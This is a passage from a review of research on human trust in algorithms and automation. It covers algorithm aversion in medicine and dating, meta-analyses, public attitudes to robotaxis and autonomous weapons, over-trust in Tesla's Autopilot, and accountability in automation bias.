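Several researchers have tried to explain the conflicting results by the type of task. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for ones that seem objective. *Trust in Algorithms* (2019), a summary of the research for marketers, describes six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. People were equally likely to click on advertisements for financial advice from an algorithm and from a human, but favoured human advice on dating. They also relied on algorithms more for tasks that were less consequential or that they had experience with, which gives the familiarity hypothesis some support.

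People's view of a task can change. According to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, more people clicked on an advertisement for an algorithm's dating advice when the advertisement included the claim that "objective, quantifiable data" was the best way to choose a partner. The algorithm was the same, so better performance cannot explain the increase, although people may have believed the advertisement's claim about performance.

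Logg and colleagues' dating experiment does not fit this explanation, because people preferred the algorithm's advice on a very subjective question. One difference is that the participants were predicting a stranger's feelings, while people who clicked on the advertisements were presumably looking for advice about their own lives.

The distinction between oneself and others also matters in medicine. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI provider than from a human one, would pay less for it, and were less sensitive to differences in performance when the provider was an AI. The researchers attributed this to "uniqueness neglect", a worry that AI will overlook a patient's characteristics and circumstances.

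Several experiments by Longoni and colleagues support the explanation that people resist medical AI because they worry it will neglect what is unique about them. People who thought of themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more. Concern about uniqueness neglect no longer produced resistance when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. The result for other patients suggests that the resistance does not come from a general belief that AI is bad at medicine.

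Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) objected that researchers were citing such findings as if accuracy made no difference to patients. They pointed out that participants in Longoni and colleagues' data preferred the AI when they knew it outperformed the human. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. In their view, people dislike automation in medicine but weigh this against cost and performance. Both sides therefore agree that people's resistance can be overcome if the AI is good enough.

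People may be more reluctant to hand moral decisions to machines. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) cites Bigman and Gray (2018), who found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions because they saw machines as "mindless". Greater accuracy might not answer this objection. Someone who believes that a judge must understand what a prison sentence means to the prisoner could still object to a program that predicts reoffending better, because it lacks that understanding.

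### Two meta-analyses

Two teams published large meta-analyses in 2025, each combining more than 400 comparisons between people and AI. Both use Cohen's *d*, which puts results from different scales into a common unit:

*d = (average response to AI − average response to humans) ÷ standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how much individual responses vary. In Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment, the averages were 0.45 and 0.30 and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so *d* was about 0.42. A negative *d* means people responded better to humans.

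*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found that, on average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans (*d* = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to an AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

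Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. The dread hypothesis predicts this difference, but people may also doubt that machines perform well in those domains, and the average responses don't distinguish between these explanations. Responses became less negative over two decades, particularly judgments of AI's competence, and aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. Better technology, greater familiarity and changes in what researchers studied could each have contributed.

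*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review in Psychological Bulletin, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personalisation. When both conditions held, the average effect favoured AI (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise it favoured humans (*d* = −0.50), which means the human would get the more favourable response about 64% of the time if responses follow a bell curve.

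The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* divides the results further. With eight extreme results left out, they were:

| How people see the decision | Average *d* | Expected range for 80% of new studies |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personalisation unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personalisation necessary | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI less capable, personalisation necessary | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
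| AI less capable, personalisation unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Because the ranges are wide, we cannot reliably predict the result of a single study from these two considerations. Even where AI seems more capable and personalisation unnecessary, a new experiment could easily find a preference for humans.

This table gives some support to the rival explanation that people mostly respond to performance, since they prefer AI only where it seems more capable. But when they think personalisation is necessary, they prefer humans even to a more capable AI, though this result rests on only 27 effects. That looks like an objection separate from performance, unless they expect the AI to be less accurate for them than it is on average.

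The review gives less support to explanations based on how emotional or analytical a task is. Thirteen people rated 93 kinds of decision on both qualities. Neither quality significantly predicted a preference for AI, whether combined with the other or with capability or personalisation. This does not directly test Castelo and colleagues' distinction, because a task can involve a lot of reasoning and still have no objectively correct answer.

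### Why the meta-analyses disagree about robots

Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots and other AI with a physical body, and less negatively to AI assistants and plain algorithms. The Psychological Bulletin review, however, found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms.

Both could be right if the review's result applies mainly to settings that favour AI. Suppose that *d* is 0.4 for robots and 0.2 for algorithms in those settings, and −0.5 for both in all other settings. If 20% of robot studies but 60% of algorithm studies take place in favourable settings, the overall average is −0.32 for robots and −0.08 for algorithms. Robots would then score lower on average even though people like them at least as much as algorithms in every setting.

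The teams also sorted and selected their evidence differently. The review used only two categories, tangible robots and intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues distinguished several kinds of AI. Coders could reasonably disagree about how to classify a self-driving car, which is a physical machine but does not look much like a robot. The review includes studies of robots in hotels and restaurants, where mistakes may have only minor consequences. People might respond very differently to a robot that carries passengers or patrols a street.

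The review also includes no articles published after 2022, so it would have missed any later change in attitudes. Zehnle and colleagues have published their data and invite other researchers to add new results, which should make it easier to find the source of the disagreement.

### Study design and remedies

The way researchers run an experiment can affect the preference they find. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies. In the Psychological Bulletin review, appreciation was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. Questionnaires may therefore exaggerate people's preferences, whether for algorithms or for other people.

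Schaap and Bosse criticise studies that tell participants less about the algorithm's expertise or accuracy than about the human's. They also cite evidence that people who say they prefer human advice do not necessarily use it more. In their three experiments, 841 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers that offered different benefits and left them different amounts of control. Schaap and Bosse found little evidence of a default aversion to algorithms. Participants cared about both benefits and control, and weighed them differently in financial and romantic decisions.

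Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, also found no aversion when people evaluated answers to both objective and subjective economic questions. Antoniou had registered the experiment's plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only convenient results. The task differed from those Dietvorst and colleagues used, so the result limits how widely their finding applies but is not a failed replication.

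Other researchers have tested ways to reduce aversion. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effects from 32 experiments and found that these methods worked, with an average effect of 0.23 on a scale similar to *d*. Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. Promising methods include presenting the task as more objective and telling people how many others found the algorithm useful.

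These methods can increase the use of a bad algorithm as well as a good one. A navigation app that thousands of people find useful in a city may be little help to a driver on a mountain road it has mapped badly. To improve calibration, a remedy would have to make people more willing to use accurate algorithms without making them equally willing to use inaccurate ones.

### When preferring a person makes sense

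Choosing a person over an algorithm is a mistake in an experiment where the algorithm is more accurate and only accuracy matters. Outside the laboratory, people often don't know how accurate either one is. A patient may know that her doctor is licensed and has treated her successfully for years, but have no comparable record for a new diagnostic program. Logg and colleagues note that it is unclear how much weight a single expert's advice deserves, so choosing a doctor over an algorithm does not in itself show bias. They also think it can be reasonable to trust a close friend over an algorithm on matters of taste.

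A program can be more accurate than a doctor on average but less accurate for unusual patients. Suppose a program diagnoses 92% of ordinary patients correctly but only 70% of patients with a rare condition, while a doctor gets 88% and 80% right. If 5% of patients have the condition, the program is better overall, at 90.9% compared with 87.6%, but a patient who knows she has the condition should choose the doctor. Her concern about being unique would be mistaken only if her condition didn't affect the program's accuracy. Many people who feel unique, however, may be ordinary in every way that matters to a diagnosis.

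People may also want someone who can listen to an objection and change the decision. Suppose a lending program wrongly refuses 4 in 100 good applicants, while a loan officer wrongly refuses 6 but corrects half of those mistakes on appeal. The officer ends up wrongly refusing only 3 in 100, so applicants have good reason to prefer her even though her first decisions are worse. They would do best if the program decided first and the officer heard appeals, because if she again corrected half the mistakes, only 2 in 100 would be wrongly refused.

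## Self-driving cars, surgery and weapons compared, 2014 to 2026

In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) compared four domains by asking the same people about self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery, autonomous weapons and automated defence against cyberattacks.

### The same questions about four technologies

Horowitz and colleagues included their questions in a national election survey of 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Respondents rated their support for each technology from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive), so the midpoint was 2.5. They also rated how willing they would be to use it. Few people will ever operate a weapon or defend a military network, so for those two technologies the second question was about use in an important military mission.

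| | Support, 2018 | Support, 2020 | Use, 2018 | Use, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.14 | 2.19 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 | 2.32 | 2.08 |
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 | 2.46 | 2.23 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 | 2.37 | 2.31 |

(The paper describes a fall in willingness to undergo autonomous surgery but gives the two figures in the opposite order. The table assumes that the description is right.)

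In 2020, average support was almost identical for autonomous vehicles, surgery and cyber defence, and differed only for weapons. Respondents worried more about the harm autonomous weapons might do to civilians than about the safety of any other technology in the survey. The dread hypothesis would predict this, but a moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill could also explain it, and the answers do not distinguish between the two.

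People's politics, and perhaps their local industries, affect which machines they accept, so a general dislike of machines does not explain the results either. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to support self-driving vehicles but more likely to support autonomous weapons. People in the ten states with the most car manufacturing were about 20% less supportive of self-driving vehicles, although that estimate is imprecise. People in the ten states with the most healthcare jobs were more supportive of autonomous surgery.

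### Three kinds of familiarity

Horowitz and colleagues expected familiarity to explain much of the variation. Separating familiarity with the technology, with delegating the task and with doing it oneself makes their results easier to understand, because each could affect acceptance differently.

The researchers scored each person in the 2020 survey from 0 to 5 on familiarity with AI. People earned points for using AI at home or at work, for recognising that the film and music recommendations they use come from algorithms, and for correctly answering two questions about what counts as AI and machine learning. A high score, compared with a low one, was associated with a 9% increase in support for self-driving vehicles, 10% for surgery and 6% for cyber defence, but no significant difference in support for weapons. Almost two-thirds of people scored 0 or 1, and only 46 of the 1,000 scored 4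 or 5.

When the researchers examined the parts of the score separately, they found that experience was related to support. People who answered the knowledge questions correctly were no more supportive of any of the four technologies, though the questions may have been too hard to measure knowledge well. But a later survey by the market research firm J.D. Power had a similar result. Pavlov reports in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* that the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, while confidence in self-driving vehicles did not change.

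In the separate results, people who used AI at home or at work were also significantly more likely to support autonomous weapons, which makes weapons look like less of an exception.

Familiarity with delegating the task had a larger effect. Someone who hires a driver through an app has already let a stranger take the wheel, so replacing that stranger with a computer is a smaller step. Horowitz and colleagues asked people how often they had used ride-hailing apps before the COVID-19 pandemic:

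| Ride-hailing before the pandemic | Support self-driving vehicles | Would use one | Not worried about safety | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 42% | 32% | 15% | 564 |
| A few times a year | 63% | 50% | 24% | 234 |
| A few times a month | 67% | 58% | 24% | 89 |
| A few times a week | 64% | 64% | 39% | 33 |
| Almost daily or more | 62% | 85% | 38% | 13 |

Support for self-driving cars differed most between people who had never used ride-hailing and people who had used it a few times a year. It was only slightly higher among more frequent users. We would expect this pattern if the first decision to trust another driver matters most, but also if people who like the idea of self-driving cars are more likely to try ride-hailing.

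Familiarity with doing the task oneself could have the opposite effect, because people who drive every day have a skill to lose and may trust it more than they trust a machine. *Adopting AI* provides only weak evidence for this. The 123 respondents without a driving licence were slightly more supportive of self-driving vehicles than licence holders were (2.52 compared with 2.37), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some people don't drive because of poor health, and this could give them other reasons to want a self-driving car or make one harder for them to use.

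Horowitz and colleagues also predicted that people would support autonomous surgery more than self-driving vehicles, because everyone already leaves surgery to a surgeon. The prediction failed. Excluding ride-hailing users, they found no significant difference between the two technologies, and people were, if anything, slightly more willing to use the vehicles.

The researchers suggest that delegating surgery differs considerably from delegating driving. A patient usually has no real alternative to a surgeon, rarely has an operation and may be unconscious throughout. A passenger chooses to be driven, often knows how to drive and can ask to get out. If so, people may carry trust over from a human to a machine only when they chose to delegate in the first place. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

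The prediction's failure also counts against the simplest controllability hypothesis. If people mainly resisted machines that replaced their own skill, they should have accepted automated surgery much more readily than self-driving cars.

Other surveys do find that drivers have a lot of confidence in themselves. *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) reports that 73% of more than 1,000 UK drivers would trust their own judgment more than the car's systems, and that 54% would not use a fully self-driving car. These figures do not show that driving experience caused the reluctance, because there is no comparison group of people who don't drive.

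People can also use an automated system for years without becoming familiar with it. The law firm Kennedys found that only 31% of UK respondents were comfortable with autonomous trains, decades after London's Victoria line began running automatically. Many passengers presumably never noticed the automation because there was an operator in every cab.

### Why these comparisons can mislead

Horowitz and colleagues found that 63% of occasional ride-hailing users support self-driving vehicles, compared with 42% of non-users. The two groups differ in other ways, and those differences could produce the whole gap. Suppose that ride-hailing changes nobody's mind, but that 70% of people who enjoy trying new services support self-driving vehicles, compared with 35% of everyone else. If 80% of ride-hailing users and 20% of non-users enjoy trying new services, then 63% of users and 42% of non-users will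 support self-driving vehicles.

The researchers adjusted for several differences, including age, sex, education and experience with AI, and ride-hailing was still associated with an increase of almost 20% in support. Demographic differences are therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, but the survey did not directly measure how much people enjoy trying new things.

Demographic characteristics were also only weakly related to acceptance of small driverless shuttles in *Acceptance of Driverless Vehicles* (Nordhoff, de Winter and colleagues, 2018), which analysed answers from 7,755 people in 116 countries. None had a correlation of 0.20 or more with general acceptance, so each on its own accounted for less than 4% of the variation. Attitudes to the vehicles, such as whether they seemed useful, mattered more. A wish to control the vehicle manually was a separate factor from general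 acceptance, so a person could like the idea of a driverless shuttle and still want to be able to steer.

Nordhoff and colleagues also found that people in richer countries were less accepting, with a correlation of −0.48 between income per person and average acceptance across 43 countries. They recruited people through an online platform that paid €0.20 for a 94-question survey, so respondents in rich and poor countries may have been unusual in different ways. People in poorer countries may also be comparing a shuttle with worse transport.

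Comparing domains raises further problems, even when the same people answer every question. The technologies offer different benefits. A self-driving car could save a commuter an hour a day, but in 2020 it was hard to imagine what advantage an autonomous surgeon would have over a human one. Self-driving cars were also further developed. A few companies were already testing them on public roads, while surgical robots in hospitals were mostly tools that a surgeon controlled.

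The institutions also differ. Hospitals have licensed staff, consent forms and complaint procedures, and armies have a chain of command. Robotaxi companies were still working out with regulators who would be liable for a crash. A respondent who gives surgery and driving the same score might fear the surgical robot's mistakes but lack confidence in the company that owns the car.

Local politics can affect acceptance for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. In San Francisco, where Waymo runs a large robotaxi service, a 2026 poll found that opinions varied with politics and age. Mass Transit quoted Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, who thought progressive opposition might come from distrust of large corporations or a distaste for AI. (Templeton also said that people used to be "very scared of elevators", for which there is less evidence than is commonly thought.)

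### Supporting a technology without wanting to use it

In the table of ride-hailing users above, most groups supported self-driving vehicles more than they wanted to use them. Among people who had used ride-hailing, about 64% supported the vehicles and 54% would use one, compared with 42% and 32% of those who had never used ride-hailing. The gap between support and willingness to use was therefore about 10 points whether or not people had used ride-hailing. It vanished among the most frequent users, but the top two groups had only 46 people, too few to draw conclusions from.

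Horowitz and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Payre and colleagues that found a similar gap between general support for fully automated cars and willingness to buy one. In a Gallup poll, about a third of Americans expected driverless cars to be common within five years, but only 19% said they would own or lease one, according to UPI's *Gallup: Most Americans not ready to own, lease driverless cars*.

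One explanation is that people see the benefits for society but worry about the risk to themselves. People can consistently support a technology without wanting to use it. A person who loves driving might be happy for her elderly neighbour to have a self-driving car, and she might also want other people to test it first. But if everyone waited for others to test it, the technology would never build a long enough record to persuade them.

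For weapons, the gap was reversed. Average support in 2020 was 2.03 in general but 2.31 for a mission of high importance to national security. Respondents would not be aboard the weapon, and most would not be near it. The wording about national security also gave them a good reason to support its use. The usual gap therefore probably depends on personal exposure to the risk, although the change in wording makes the comparison imperfect.

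### Opinion about self-driving cars since 2017

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has regularly asked US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

| Survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The 2018 increase came soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported the figures, and Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, linked the increase to several widely reported crashes, two of them fatal. The link is plausible and fits the idea that news coverage makes risks seem larger, but it rests on a comparison of two surveys, and fear could have risen for other reasons.

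In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

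AAA's surveys show no surge of fear after the Cruise crash. Automotive Fleet described the 2023 jump in fear as the biggest since 2020, but AAA published that result in March 2023, seven months before the crash. In the next survey, after the crash, the share of drivers who were afraid had fallen by two percentage points, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. The crash might have prevented a larger fall, and AAA did refer to well-publicised incidents when it explained the 2024 result.

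The crash damaged Cruise much more than it damaged public opinion of self-driving cars. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, while Waymo kept expanding. People and regulators may distinguish between companies more than a national survey question about "self-driving cars" can measure.

Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reported that 13% of drivers in 2025 said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier. In October 2026, Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* suggested that Americans may be becoming more open to the idea. Britain looks more cautious. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reported in November that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share in any of the eight countries.

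A longer survey series from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), shows that drivers have become more comfortable with some kinds of automation and less comfortable with others. Researchers surveyed about 2,000 people a year, showing them a video about the standard levels of driving automation before asking about each level. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 4, it drives itself under some conditions, and at Level 5, it can do so anywhere.

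Between 2019 and 2025, trust in Level 2 automation rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Reported comfort with Level 5 automation rose for subways and trains but fell for robotaxis, buses and privately owned cars.

Familiarity with automation in general does not explain these opposite trends, because the same population heard more about it over those years. Respondents may have been thinking about performance, since a train runs on a closed track and a robotaxi does not. Malfunction was their most common worry at every level, and 80.6% were very or extremely concerned about it at Level 5, compared with 47.2% at Level 2.

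The foundation's researchers also compared the answers that 316 drivers gave at the start and end of the period. Of those who originally preferred Level 5, 57.1% later chose a lower level. This figure may overstate disillusionment, because people who start at the top of a scale can only move down. About 48.5% of those who started at Level 0 moved up, so some of the change may just be people giving less extreme answers the second time.

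### Attitudes after a ride and near a local service

In the Pew Research Center survey that Bishop reported, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable in one, compared with 5% of people who had never ridden in one.

Some or all of this difference could arise because people who are already comfortable are more likely to take rides. In a sample of 5,119, about 256 people had ridden, and about 102 of them were very comfortable. So were about 238 of the people who had not ridden. This means about 30% of the very comfortable people had taken a ride, compared with about 3% of everyone else. If rides changed nobody's mind, comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely to ride. That is a large difference but not an absurd one, since few people pay to do something that frightens them. A study could settle this by offering free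 rides to randomly chosen people and questioning everyone before and after.

Evidence about experience with less advanced systems has the same problem. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that drivers who used features such as lane keeping and automatic braking were 68% more likely to trust semi-autonomous cars, but many people who distrust these features would avoid buying or using them.

Seeing local robotaxis drive around without incident might make people more comfortable with them, even people who never ride in one. Briefly's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a survey of more than 3,000 Americans in which 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal. Acceptance was higher where people had more exposure to the service.

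However, these areas were already different before the robotaxis arrived. Waymo mostly operates in large cities, and Marist Poll found in 2025 that 31% of people in big cities would be very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 3% in small towns. Living in a city may therefore affect people's willingness to ride more than living near a Waymo does.

Having a robotaxi service nearby also does not guarantee that people will accept it. In *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), researchers questioned 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo was already operating. Only 5% had used a robotaxi, the same share as nationwide, and most doubted that the service was safe.

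Willingness to use a service and approval of the company behind it can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reported in October 2026 that more Americans were considering Waymo while their general impression of the company was getting worse. People might find a service useful but dislike what it does to traffic or to taxi drivers. They might also have heard of it more often, in both good and bad contexts.

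### How safe robotaxis are

Waymo says its cars have 90% fewer crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflates, according to Briefly. The 90% presumably refers to crashes that cause serious injuries, which the company usually reports separately. Waymo also says its cars do better than human drivers around pedestrians and cyclists, though its cars have been in fatal crashes.

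Analysts compare crashes per mile for robotaxis and for human drivers in similar places. If robotaxis have 82% fewer airbag crashes, they have 18 over the distance in which human drivers have 100, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe on that measure.

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so a careful driver may gain less than the average suggests. A fair benchmark is also hard to choose because human crash rates vary a lot between motorways and city streets. In addition, people don't report every minor crash to the police, whereas robotaxi companies have to report theirs. Airbag and serious-injury crashes are good measures partly because they are hard to overlook.

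Deaths are too rare to compare reliably until robotaxis have driven much further. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. A robotaxi fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over 200 million miles, but about 9% of the time it would have none by luck. Having no deaths over that distance would be encouraging but not conclusive.

A rider might also care about robotaxi behavior that crash statistics do not capture well. The AAA Foundation mentions robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses, entered active police scenes and made illegal U-turns. Most of these mistakes injure nobody, but they can make people doubt that the car understands what it is doing.

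### How much safer people want them to be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) tried to find the level of risk people would accept. They gave 499 people scenarios with different rates of traffic risk, which some judged for human-driven cars and others for self-driving cars. They then compared the rates that the same proportion of each group would accept. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. For half of the respondents to find the risk broadly acceptable, it would have to be about 100 times lower than existing traffic risk.

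Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, studied the reasons for such demands in three experiments with a total of 4,566 people. They attributed the demands partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average, both of which were hard to overcome. The researchers concluded that advocates of self-driving cars might be wrong to emphasise safety so much.

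Overconfidence can make a strict safety demand seem reasonable to the person making it. Suppose a driver believes she is half as likely to crash as the average driver. A car that is 40% less likely to crash than the average driver would seem more dangerous to her than her own driving, and she would want one that at least halves the average risk. Refusing the car is a good decision if she is right about her skill, but if she is an average driver, she turns down a 40% reduction in her risk.

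Her demand makes less sense as a rule for everyone, because a regulator who adopts it also keeps average and bad drivers from switching, and their crashes endanger her too.

Waymo's airbag figure of 5.6 times exceeds the lower threshold that Liu and colleagues found, yet most Americans don't want to ride. They may not know the figures, or may not believe a company's account of its own safety. The two measures also differ, since an airbag crash is usually much less serious than a fatal one. But in a March 2026 survey of 2,081 Americans, trust stayed limited even when respondents were asked to assume that the cars were completely safe, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. Similarly, YouGov found that Londoners tend to expect self-driving cars to become as safe as human-driven ones, although most are uncomfortable with them now.

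Other conditions reflect specific doubts about performance. In YouGov's 2025 American poll, 29% said they would feel comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather, and 11% said they would in any conditions.

### The cost of waiting for a safer car

A strict safety threshold can lead to more deaths if it keeps self-driving cars off the road after they have become safer than human drivers. Suppose 40,000 people die on a country's roads each year, roughly as many as in the United States, and self-driving cars would do 10% of the driving as soon as they were allowed. If people kept doing that share of the driving, they would cause 4,000 deaths a year.

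Suppose also that self-driving cars would cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers in the first year, and that this reduction grows by six percentage points a year, whether or not the cars are allowed, until it reaches 80% in the eleventh year and stays there. The cars are then five times as safe as human drivers. If the government allows them immediately, they save 800 lives in the first year and 2,960 in the tenth. If it waits until they are five times as safe, 18,800 more people die over the ten years.

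The total depends heavily on the assumptions. A slower rollout would put fewer lives at stake at first. But if companies need experience on public roads to improve their cars, waiting would also delay those improvements, and more people would die.

The best argument for waiting is that an early crash could provoke a backlash. Suppose a horrifying accident leads the government to ban self-driving cars after their first year and to keep the ban until the end of the fifteenth. The early start saves 800 lives, but the ban leads to 3,200 more deaths in each of the five years when the stricter policy would have allowed the cars. Starting early would therefore lead to 15,200 more deaths than waiting. If a later start carried no risk of a ban, the government should start early only if it thinks the chance of such a backlash is below about 55%.

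Cruise's crash suggests that such a long national ban is unlikely, since Cruise's service ended but its main competitor stayed on the road. One case is not much evidence, though, and a crash that killed several children might have a very different effect.

Opponents can also question the estimate that the cars are safer. If the cars caused 20% more deaths than human drivers, the early start would kill an extra 800 people in the first year. A regulator could limit this danger by allowing a small fleet first and expanding it as evidence accumulates. Another objection is that the trade is unfair, because the people a self-driving car kills may not be the people who would have died otherwise, and a pedestrian never agreed to it.

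### Drivers who trust partial automation too much

Most Americans are afraid of fully self-driving cars, but some trust partly automated ones too much. With a Level 2 system such as Tesla's Autopilot, the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The AAA Foundation cites evidence that some drivers do other things while using these systems, and that many frequently switch them off or stop using them.

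In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation into misuse of Tesla's Autopilot. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes and analysed 467 of them in detail. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle when an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part.

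NHTSA blamed Autopilot as well as drivers. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that let them do so little, and that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall was enough.

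These findings show that over-trust contributed to some serious crashes, but not whether drivers crash more often with Autopilot than without it. To determine that, investigators would need to know how many miles people drive with the system on and how dangerous those roads are. Teslas also transmit more data after a crash than many other cars, so the number of known crashes is not a fair way to compare manufacturers.

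A more reliable self-driving system can lead to more crashes if drivers supervise it less closely. Suppose a car fails to detect a hazard once every 1,000 miles, and its driver, who does not trust it, catches 99.9% of these failures. She crashes once every million miles. The manufacturer then improves the system so it fails only once every 10,000 miles. She starts reading messages on her phone and catches only 98% of the failures, so she now crashes once every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before.

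Robotaxi passengers cannot make this mistake, because nobody expects them to watch the road. Yet in the AAA Foundation's surveys, drivers considered Levels 2 and 3 the safest and Level 5 the least safe, and over time fewer of them considered Level 4 safe. (At Level 3 the car drives itself, but the driver must take over when alerted.) People may prefer a car that leaves them in charge, even though this requires the kind of monitoring that people do badly. The preference doesn't prove that drivers misjudge the risks, since nobody could buy a Level 5 car and an attentive driver may be very safe with Level 2. It becomes dangerous when drivers who want to stay in charge stop paying attention.

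Confusion about what is on sale adds to the problem. In a SurveyUSA poll of 1,200 adults, a fifth wrongly believed people could already own a completely driverless car, and almost half said they would never get into a self-driving taxi, according to Butler Eagle's *Americans still don't trust self-driving cars, poll shows*. AAA wants carmakers to use consistent names for the systems they sell, according to Automotive Fleet.

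Misunderstanding may also distort surveys of how many people have ridden in a driverless car. Gizmodo reported that about one in ten Americans told Gallup they had. That is roughly twice the share in Pew's survey a few months later. Different samples and wording could explain the gap, but some of Gallup's respondents may have mistakenly counted a ride in a friend's Tesla.

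## Who answers when automation fails, 2000 to 2026

When a partly automated car crashes because its driver was reading a message, somebody has to decide how to divide the blame between the driver and the carmaker. According to the accountability hypothesis, people hand tasks to machines more readily when they know who will answer for such failures.

People may have to answer for a failure in two ways. Psychologists use "accountability" to mean a person's expectation, before she acts, that she will have to justify what she does. Liability means having to pay for the harm or face punishment afterwards.

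Having to explain a decision and being liable for it can each make people more or less willing to delegate. A loan officer who has to explain every refusal to the applicant may avoid a program whose decisions come without reasons. But if her bank has approved the program, following it may be the easiest choice to defend. The effect of liability depends more on who bears it. A driver who could go to prison for her car's mistakes has a reason to keep driving it herself, but she loses that reason if the manufacturer is liable instead.

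### Expecting to explain a decision

Much of the research on accountability concerns automation bias, in which people follow an automated cue instead of checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simplified flight simulation in which some students had an automated aid. Of the six events the aid failed to report, these students missed an average of 2.44, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew their other instruments were always accurate.

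In 2000 the psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published an experiment on whether accountability reduces errors. They told some participants that they would have to justify either their overall performance or a specific part of it. People who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as keeping a symbol on a moving target, did not have this benefit. People apparently put their effort into what they expected to have to justify, so an employer who asks staff to justify only their speed should not expect them to check the machine more carefully.

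The result was weaker among professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in computerised cockpits, and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Professional pilots may already expect to answer for their flying, in which case an experimenter's instructions would add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation, but the researchers found this link only when they went back over the data, and conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more.

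Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites a review which found that accountability usually helps most when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and do not know their audience. An employee who knows that her manager loves the new software, for example, could satisfy him just by using it.

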